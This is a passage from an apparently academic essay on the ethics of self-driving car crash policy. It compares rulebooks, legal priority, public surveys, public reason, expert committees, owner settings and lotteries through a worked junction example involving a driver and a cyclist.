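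If designers remove age from the data and refit the model, some of its influence may return through other factors. In a survey where larger groups tended to contain more children, the new model's weight on group size would include part of people's concern for children. Deleting age from the finished model avoids this error, but designers can still bring age back through a substitute. Savulescu says that British doctors did something similar in the pandemic by sorting patients by "frailty", which stood in for their chance of survival and for the length and quality of life they could expect. UK law did not list frailty as a protected category. A car that gave shorter people more weight could likewise favour children without using age.

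Sütfeld and colleagues also think that observed choices can help to decide between theories that contradict each other, and can supply numbers where a theory gives only a direction. Settling the conflict between equality and total risk requires such a number. The public has a larger role here than the word "deletion" suggests, because people's choices determine all the values that are left once the forbidden factors are gone.

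### Rules without a complete ranking

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi et al., 2019) describes a method that can work without weights. Each rule measures how badly a manoeuvre violates some requirement, from zero upwards. Designers rank the rules by priority but may leave some pairs unranked. One manoeuvre is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a rule with higher priority. The company nuTonomy was using the method on its self-driving cars.

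We can write the conflict at Anna and Ben's junction as two rules, one against total risk and one against inequality. If total risk has priority, the car chooses Q, and if equality has priority, it chooses P. If the rules are unranked, neither manoeuvre is better than the other, but the car can still reject R, which is as equal as P but twice as dangerous. The rulebook thus excludes a bad option while leaving the choice between P and Q open. Designers can rank the two rules later without overturning any comparison the rulebook has already made.

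The drawbacks resemble those of Savulescu's ordered stages. If two rules are unranked, the car may have no instruction. Once they are ranked, a tiny difference on the higher rule outweighs any difference on the lower one. If equality ranked highest, the car would level down by preferring R to Q, so designers would again need a filter or a margin.

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou and colleagues (2021) examined how well a rulebook matches people's preferences. They assembled 92 traffic scenarios, each with several possible drives, and asked people which of two drives they preferred. They scored every drive by how far it violated each of 14 driving rules written by experts. Using these scores, they compared a rulebook they had written without looking at people's answers to several models trained on those answers, including decision trees and logistic regression.

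The 14 rules predicted people's choices with high accuracy. The rulebook was somewhat less accurate than the trained models, though not excessively so, and it was easy to interpret. Its mistakes pointed to possible improvements, including new rules. It is sensible for experts to write the rules, use the crowd's choices to find where they fit badly, and then decide whether to change them. Since the participants judged ordinary driving, their answers are also more relevant to everyday decisions than votes about certain death. But the participants bore none of the risk. A study of the trade-off between equality and total risk would also need rules that measure how each drive divides danger between people.

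A rulebook could also include legal duties. Designers would give these the highest priority and ask the public only about pairs of rules that the law does not rank.

### Law first, then preferences

Poszler and colleagues want societal preferences to count only where they comply with regulations. The case of Anna and Ben at the junction shows how far putting regulations first can settle conflicts between ethical requirements.

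The law comes first, and it bans neither P nor Q. If a court reads the duty to reduce harm as a duty to minimise total harm, the law requires Q and there is no need to consult the public. Otherwise, the choice depends on screened public preferences.

The best available evidence, the German slider survey, implied a weight on equality below 0.20. With plain sums, the threshold at the junction is 0.22, so the car chooses Q. With averages, the threshold is 0.125, and the weight could be above or below it. More importantly, the respondents never faced a choice like the one between Anna and Ben. After screening, we therefore have no public preference about P and Q, and researchers would have to run a new survey.

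Suppose they ran one and 60% chose Q. The next step in CREP is to compare this with the theories.

| Theory | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Q | Total risk is 0.16, not 0.20 |
| Contractualism with an equal chance of being Anna or Ben | Q | Average risk is 0.08, not 0.10 |
| Contractualism that guards against the worst position | P | Highest individual risk is 0.10, not 0.15 |
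| Egalitarianism | P | Both people have the same risk |

Two arguments favour each manoeuvre, but that tally depends on which arguments are included. The two for Q rest on the same sum, and a group that admits only one version of contractualism can create a majority for either manoeuvre by choosing which version. Savulescu mentions prioritarianism, a theory that gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, as a way to combine utility and equality. It doesn't end the deadlock, because it requires some priority for Ben without fixing how much. One way to apply it is to raise each person's risk to a power before adding, with a lower total being better. With a power of 2, P scores 0.0200 and Q scores 0.0226, so P is better. With a power of 1.5, P scores 0.063 and Q scores 0.059, so Q is better.

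Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for cases where the public wants a policy that some moral theories support and others reject. Such a policy may be legitimate but has only a qualified moral justification. They suggest that when theories conflict, we can weight them by how well they reflect the public's views. But then the majority's views would count twice, once directly and once through the theories, and the theories could no longer act as a check on the majority.

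CREP can still recommend Q here, but only because most people chose it. That may be good enough. Serious arguments support both manoeuvres, so Ben could not say that the majority had imposed something no reasonable theory accepts. A screened majority is also a better basis for the choice than a manufacturer's guess, though it would be a weaker one if the majority were 52%, or if most respondents were people who are usually in Anna's position.

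The human-rights tie-breaker probably doesn't help. Anna and Ben have the same right to life, and if Ben's higher risk comes from the layout of the junction, Q doesn't discriminate against him. The answer could change if the people in his position were mostly children walking to school, because European law recognises indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Human rights might then favour P because of who tends to stand where Ben does, but that wouldn't mean that equal risk matters more than total risk in general.

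### What changes if preferences come first

The result can depend on whether the vote or the law is applied first, even if the law and people's opinions stay the same. Suppose the public votes on three rules for cars, one of which, protecting the younger person, is unlawful. That rule gets 40% of the vote, equal risk gets 35% and lowest total risk gets 25%. If the vote comes first, the age rule wins but is then ruled out, so the runner-up, equal risk, replaces it. If the law is applied first, supporters of the age rule have to choose between the other two. If three-quarters of them prefer lowest total risk, it wins by 55% to 45%. It is better to ask people only about lawful options, because a runner-up may have come second only because an unlawful option took votes from another lawful one.

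A more fundamental reason to put preferences first is that laws can be wrong. John Harris, a philosopher who dismissed the Moral Machine as useless, complained that its researchers showed no awareness of the law. Paulo and colleagues reply that it would be circular to call a preference immoral merely because it conflicts with a law, since one could equally say the law should change. Legislators can turn majority preferences into law as long as they respect constitutional rights.

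Whether law or public preferences should come first therefore depends on who is deciding. A carmaker has to follow the law whatever surveys show. Even if a screened and stable majority wanted large differences in age to count, a German manufacturer would still have to ignore age. A parliament can change its own statutes to reflect public preferences, and so let them influence cars through legislation, but it has to stay within the constitution and international obligations. The German parliament could consider repealing its ban on weighting people by age, but carmakers would still be bound by the same ban in the EU regulation.

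Preferences and law are also less separate than either order implies. The emergency corridor required by traffic law may have shaped the German slider answers. Researchers can correct for that effect because it shows up as a difference between left and right. If decades of traffic law have also shaped how much risk people think a car may impose on a cyclist, no comparison within one country will reveal it.

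## Objections to letting public opinion decide

A perfect survey about the junction would include everyone in the country, and they would all understand the risks and give answers that didn't depend on the wording. If 60% chose Q, which has the lower total risk but leaves Ben with a risk of 0.15, Ben could still ask why that result should bind him. Better survey methods can't settle that question, because it is about what a majority's preference can justify.

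### From what people think to what is right

The survey shows that most people want the car to choose Q. It doesn't follow that the car should choose Q, unless we add that cars should do what most people want. That is a moral claim, and another survey can't prove it, since we would again need a reason to go by the result. Philosophers call this the is–ought gap and usually trace it to David Hume.

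Value sensitive design is a method of building human values into technology from the start. Some of its developers claim that people everywhere hold certain values, and that this fact can guide designers. In *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) reply that even if people everywhere do hold these values, it does not follow that they should. They still want designers to listen to the people affected, who can point out what matters and suggest trade-offs, but they think the reasons for a choice have to come from ethical theory.

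They recommend theories made up of mid-level principles, such as respect for autonomy, which a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept, and they acknowledge the criticism that people rank and balance such principles differently. This is a serious problem at the junction, where most people would accept both low total risk and equal treatment as principles and disagree only about which should take priority.

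Defenders of surveys can try to supply the missing moral premise, for example by treating opinion as evidence about what is right. When ten doctors agree on a diagnosis, their agreement is a reason to believe it, even though it doesn't make the diagnosis true. Savulescu and colleagues treat widely shared moral intuitions in much the same way. The political philosopher David Miller, whom Paulo and colleagues cite, holds that we should test theories of justice partly against everyday beliefs about justice.

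Large numbers can make such evidence very strong. According to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, if each of 101 people has a 55% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 people, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if each person has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 84% of the time with 101 people and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,001. Savulescu and colleagues point out that belief in the inferiority of women was once almost universal, so numbers alone don't protect against prejudice. Errors about traffic may also not be independent, because people who learned to drive under the same laws can all make the same mistake.

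An experiment by Bergmann and colleagues suggests a more modest use for public opinion, which is to treat strong disagreement with a rule as a reason to check it again. They had 189 people drive a virtual car towards a group of adults, whom they could spare only by driving onto the pavement and hitting one person there. Participants drove onto the pavement in about 90% of trials, despite the German ethics commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people. Bergmann and colleagues don't conclude that the commission was wrong, but they want the reasons for its rules explained and discussed in public, and the rules reconsidered if people's attitudes don't change much.

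The other option is to argue that people are entitled to a say in the rules they live under, especially where reasonable people disagree. On this view, majority support can make a rule legitimate even if the majority is wrong.

These two replies depend on the opinions of different people. If a thousand Canadians carefully study a German junction and favour P, their judgment may be good evidence about fairness because they have nothing at stake, but it has no authority over German roads. If German voters choose Q, their vote can give that rule authority even if a careless campaign makes it poor evidence. The Moral Machine's worldwide reach therefore helps the first reply but hardly matters to the second. A survey may not be enough for the second reply, because it gives no say to the people it leaves out. Savulescu and colleagues accept that an unpopular law can be legitimate if the public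 took part in making it, so legitimacy doesn't depend only on measured support.

Paulo and colleagues mention a more radical reply, metaethical relativism, which holds that whether a moral judgment is true depends on the beliefs, traditions or feelings of individuals or groups. If so, public opinion could help make a rule right instead of merely indicating that it is. But a relativist has to say which group counts. If drivers and cyclists have different moral beliefs, relativism may give two answers for the same junction, and the car can follow only one.

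All three replies rely on a moral or philosophical premise that no survey provides, so Jacobs and Huldtgren are right that opinion data can't settle the matter alone. A 60% majority is weak evidence about P and Q when serious theories support each side. The appeal to legitimacy is more convincing here, because the disagreement is reasonable and the car has to do something. It is less convincing if some people have no real chance of winning the vote.

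### When the same people always lose

Suppose 80% of voters drive and 20% cycle, and that at junctions like this one the driver is always in Anna's position and the cyclist in Ben's. Drivers then have a selfish reason to vote for Q, which cuts their own risk from 0.10 to 0.01. They would have the same reason to prefer a manoeuvre that gave them a risk of 0.09 and the cyclist 0.30, even though this would nearly double total risk from 0.20 to 0.39. We therefore can't tell from the vote on Q whether the public cares about total risk or whether drivers, who are the majority, are voting to reduce their own.

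People usually accept losing a vote because they expect to win others, but this vote makes the cyclists less safe on every trip. Paulo and colleagues give a similar example, in which 70% of a population is elderly and votes for cars to save the elderly before the young. They think majority judgments have an important part in public morality as long as the majority isn't targeting an identifiable minority. They say that if people want to sacrifice a minority for dubious reasons, we must be able to dismiss that preference "somehow".

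John Harris objects to asking the public such questions at all. In a passage that Savulescu and colleagues quote, he calls it "outrageous in the extreme" that individual preferences might decide who lives and who dies. He supports this with two English cases. In 1884, a court tried two shipwrecked sailors for murder after they killed and ate an unconscious cabin boy to save themselves and a third man. In 2000, after complicated legal proceedings, surgeons received permission to separate conjoined twins, although the operation would kill the weaker one. Harris concludes that a democracy needs a careful process for deciding what it may impose on innocent people without their consent, and that it is naive to think programmers can settle this in advance.

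Another objection to applying the Moral Machine's findings directly is that doing so would violate human dignity. Visitors to the website tended to spare people of high status, so a car that followed their preferences would protect a homeless man less than an executive crossing the same road. A government that required this would be ranking his life below the executive's, even if no car ever hit him. That would be equally insulting however many people had voted for it.

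The usual reply is that some things should never go to a vote. Constitutional democracies already prevent majorities from passing laws that violate fundamental rights. Hölzer reports that Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's researchers, has said the team included social status to show the limits of using such experiments for policy. The experiment didn't ask about ethnicity or religion. Savulescu and colleagues expect that many people would favour their own group if asked, and think policymakers should ignore that preference however strong it is. Limits of this kind answer the objection from dignity because they rule out favouring high-status people.

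Paulo and colleagues also dispute what Harris infers from the English cases. The sailors and surgeons faced a single emergency, whereas a regulator makes a general rule for situations that will recur. The twins case also departed somewhat from the old rule that necessity is no defence to murder. In German law, a drowning sailor who pushes another off a plank that can hold only one may go unpunished, although the act remains illegal. Paulo and colleagues warn that keeping such acts illegal to avoid approving them could mean letting a car kill two people when it could have spared one. Their argument is persuasive when both people are already in danger, but it gives much less support to endangering a cyclist who would otherwise have been safe.

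Bans on ranking people by traits such as age or wealth don't help Ben if he is in danger because he cycles. He needs a limit on the risk a rule may impose on anyone. Suppose nobody's average risk at the junction may exceed 0.12. Q would then be allowed only if Ben were in the exposed position on at most 79% of his trips. If he were there every time, the car would have to choose P regardless of the vote. But somebody has to choose the limit, and a majority of drivers could set it at 0.15. The limit protects cyclists only if the majority can't easily change it, for example because it is part of a constitution or a court enforces it.

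### Acceptance as a reason

Another argument for following public opinion is that self-driving cars can't save lives if people refuse to use them. Bergmann and colleagues write that road traffic kills about 1.3 million people a year. They expect self-driving cars to prevent many of these deaths, but say that whether society accepts the cars may depend on how they behave. Awad and the Moral Machine team similarly assumed that ethicists' work would be "useless" if their recommendations were too far from what the public thinks.

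An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year. If every car were self-driving, there would be 400 deaths under rule A and 500 under the more popular rule B. Suppose also that 20% of drivers would switch to self-driving cars under A and 60% under B, and that deaths would fall in proportion. There would then be 880 deaths under A and 700 under B, so the rule that is less safe per car would save 180 more lives.

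Those lives are a moral reason to choose B, but choosing it is still a concession. Similarly, hostages' lives may be an excellent reason to pay a ransom, but they don't show that the kidnappers deserve the money. If enough buyers refused any car that gave homeless pedestrians the same protection as other people, giving in to them would also save more lives. Acceptance therefore can't make a rule fair, and anyone worse off under B still has a complaint.

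The argument also depends on facts that governments can change. Buyers may care more about price than about how a car distributes risk. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that if people are reluctant to buy a more ethical car, the state could offer incentives or even compel them to. If a subsidy raised the share of drivers who switched under A to 60%, deaths would fall to 640, and there would be no reason to adopt B instead. A government that adopts B for the sake of acceptance should therefore keep checking whether B is still necessary.

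Manufacturers need buyers, so the argument from public acceptance gives the most influence to people who can refuse to buy. Cyclists and pedestrians can't refuse to share the road with self-driving cars, and their disapproval does little to slow sales unless they protest loudly enough to affect politics. The argument therefore gives Ben less influence than a fair vote would, although he bears more of the risk.

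The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2018 that self-driving cars pose mainly a political problem, which calls for a compromise between people with different values. On one reading, any rule that the public accepts would do. Another philosopher, Geoff Keeling, objected in 2020 that the public might accept an immoral rule, and that its immorality would be a reason to reject it. In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (2021), Brändle and Schmidt discuss this dispute and agree with Keeling, but worry that his test of immorality could come from a moral theory that other citizens reasonably reject. They look for a moral justification that does not depend on any one moral theory.

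### Answers without reasons

Suppose three people choose Q in a survey. The first wants as few injuries as possible, the second drives and wants to be safe, and the third dislikes cyclists. The survey records the same answer for all three, but only the first has a reason that could justify Q to Ben.

Harris compares the Moral Machine to a computer game. He thinks public morality developed slowly through history, art, literature and personal experience, and that instant choices between pictures ignore all of this. He likens settling ethics by such votes to asking people whether they would prefer the world to be flat. Paulo and colleagues reply that majorities can be wrong, but so can individuals, including moral philosophers. They also quote Bonnefon's explanation that the experiment was never meant to decide by poll what cars ought to do. These are good reasons to consult the public, but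 the survey still didn't record why people chose as they did.

A citizens' jury could recover some of them. Drivers on the jury would have to defend Q to people who cycle, and "I would be safer" is unlikely to persuade anyone in Ben's position. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair, in their book, give philosophers a supporting role in such debates, helping to formulate principles, point out their implications and criticise the arguments.

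A jury can also reject the question, unlike someone choosing between two pictures of a crash. It could recommend a cycle lane or a lower speed limit, which might make both P and Q unnecessary. In Justice Everywhere's *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, Himmelreich says that philosophers, often following the public discussion, have concentrated on whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable. He thinks other problems, such as protecting cars from hackers, are also ethical, although people often don't see them that way. Brändle and Schmidt want a debate about whether to allow self-driving cars at all.

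Juries are small, however, and people outside the room don't hear the arguments. Confident speakers may have too much influence. If the jurors still disagree at the end, they have to vote, and cyclists may be outnumbered again. But unlike people answering a survey, the jurors will have heard the other side's reasons.

Public reason, an idea from John Rawls's later work, requires citizens to justify rules about fundamental matters in terms that every reasonable citizen could accept, whatever else they believe. Rawls thought this was necessary because free societies will always contain religions, philosophies and worldviews that are reasonable but incompatible. He called the convictions that all these worldviews share an overlapping consensus. Brändle and Schmidt apply public reason to self-driving cars because the cars endanger people's lives, and protecting life is a fundamental right.

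Brändle and Schmidt's procedure starts by finding out which relevant convictions reasonable citizens share, a task for both sociologists and philosophers. Some of these convictions will conflict. For instance, people may believe in a right to mobility but also believe that nobody has a right to impose a serious health risk on others. Brändle and Schmidt resolve such conflicts by applying reflective equilibrium to the shared convictions only and choosing the set that is most plausible overall. A rule for cars is justified if it belongs to that set, though new experience or arguments can reopen the question.

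Public reason differs from a poll because the number of supporters isn't enough to justify a rule. If 95% of people backed a rule only because their religion taught it, the rule would not be justified to the other 5%. Public reason also differs from CREP, which gives a policy more credit if several moral theories support it. Neither utilitarianism nor Kantian ethics can serve as a premise in public reason, because reasonable people reject each of them. Their supporters have to argue from convictions that others share.

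Brändle and Schmidt offer two main arguments for this approach. The first is that it makes rules more stable. If Q were only a compromise imposed by the stronger side, cyclists would have good reason to reverse it once they gained enough power. People are more likely to keep a rule that fits their own sense of justice, and engineers need rules that last. The second argument is political autonomy, since citizens can regard a rule as their own if it follows from their convictions.

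The second argument is controversial. Andersson, in *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, responds to Blain Neufeld's attempt to base public reason on political autonomy, arguing that in realistic circumstances autonomy will often count against public reason. If he is right, Brändle and Schmidt's similar appeal to autonomy may be weaker too, though they could still rely on stability.

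Public reason rules out some arguments for Q, such as the claim that cyclists matter less. It probably can't choose between P and Q, because both sides can appeal to convictions that nearly everyone shares. Supporters of Q can say that an injury is bad whoever suffers it, and supporters of P can say that everyone has an equal claim to safety. Brändle and Schmidt admit that researchers may misjudge how much weight citizens give to a shared conviction, and the dispute between P and Q is entirely about weight. They also expect some societies to have much less consensus than others.

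The consensus also depends on which views count as "reasonable." Rawlsians don't need to justify a rule to someone who denies that cyclists are his equals, because they don't count that view as reasonable. This seems right, but it means they must make a moral judgment about whose objections matter before they look for a consensus.

### Experts, owners and lotteries

If public opinion doesn't decide, something else has to, and the alternatives need justifying too.

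An expert committee knows more than the public about what happens in a collision and has more time to think. But the German ethics commission couldn't agree on whether a car may endanger one person to save several. Bonnefon does not object to trusting well-informed specialists, but regrets that citizens could not state their preferences, particularly where the specialists disagreed. Savulescu and colleagues point out that policymakers could choose experts who share their biases. Moral theories also rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose lives may be atypical, so excluding the public risks a "tyranny of the unusual few".

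Jacobs and Huldtgren cite a related criticism, that people who work in value sensitive design often fail to state their own values and so claim more impartiality than they have. They suggest that designers name their moral principles at the start of a project. This would help critics, but declaring a principle doesn't give anyone the right to impose it.

Experts can tell us how likely Ben is to be hurt under each manoeuvre, but they have no similar authority on whether it is acceptable to raise his risk by 0.05 to lower Anna's by 0.09. However, Paulo and colleagues suggest that some survey participants might prefer to leave such decisions to experts. If most voters deliberately chose to do so, the committee's authority would come from the public.

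Letting each owner decide has some appeal because drivers already choose how cautiously to drive, and liberal societies let adults risk their own lives, but that freedom doesn't extend to risking Ben's life. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, as Savulescu and colleagues report them, people rated their willingness to buy a car at 50 out of 100 if it protected them and their families, and at 19 if it would sacrifice them. Savulescu and colleagues expect that owners who could choose whom to protect would favour people like themselves, or just their own families. The majority's preferences would then prevail through millions of individual settings, without a vote.

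Owners could even make themselves worse off. Suppose a protective setting takes 2 units off the owner's yearly risk and adds a total of 3 units to other people's. If everyone on the road owned such a car and switched the setting on, each person's risk would rise by 1 unit on average. Yet each owner would still be safer with it on, whatever the others did. Cyclists would fare worst, because they would bear some of the added risk without getting the protection.

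A one-way setting would be easier to defend. Owners could accept more risk than the standard rule requires to spare others, but never less. This would respect their freedom to risk their own lives without giving them power over anyone outside the car. But a parent who used it would also be accepting more risk for any children in the car.

With a lottery, nobody needs to claim better judgment than anyone else. If the car tossed a coin between P and Q at every junction, each principle would win half the time, but Ben's average risk would be 0.125 and Anna's only 0.055. To treat Anna and Ben equally, the lottery would need a third manoeuvre that exposed Anna exactly as Q exposes Ben. Tossing a coin between that manoeuvre and Q would in effect have them take turns being exposed, which is better for both than P. A lottery is an excellent solution where the road allows this, but many junctions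 are dangerous from only one side.

Someone also has to set the lottery's odds. If the designers listed two slightly different versions of P alongside Q and gave all three options the same odds, the probability of an equal outcome would rise from a half to two-thirds. The problem is more serious when the groups differ in size. With five people against one, a fair coin toss leads to three deaths on average. A lottery weighted by group size would save the five with a probability of five-sixths, which lowers the average to about 1.7 deaths but leaves the single person only a one-in-six chance of survival. Choosing between these lotteries means deciding how much equality matters compared with total harm, which is the decision the lottery was supposed to avoid.
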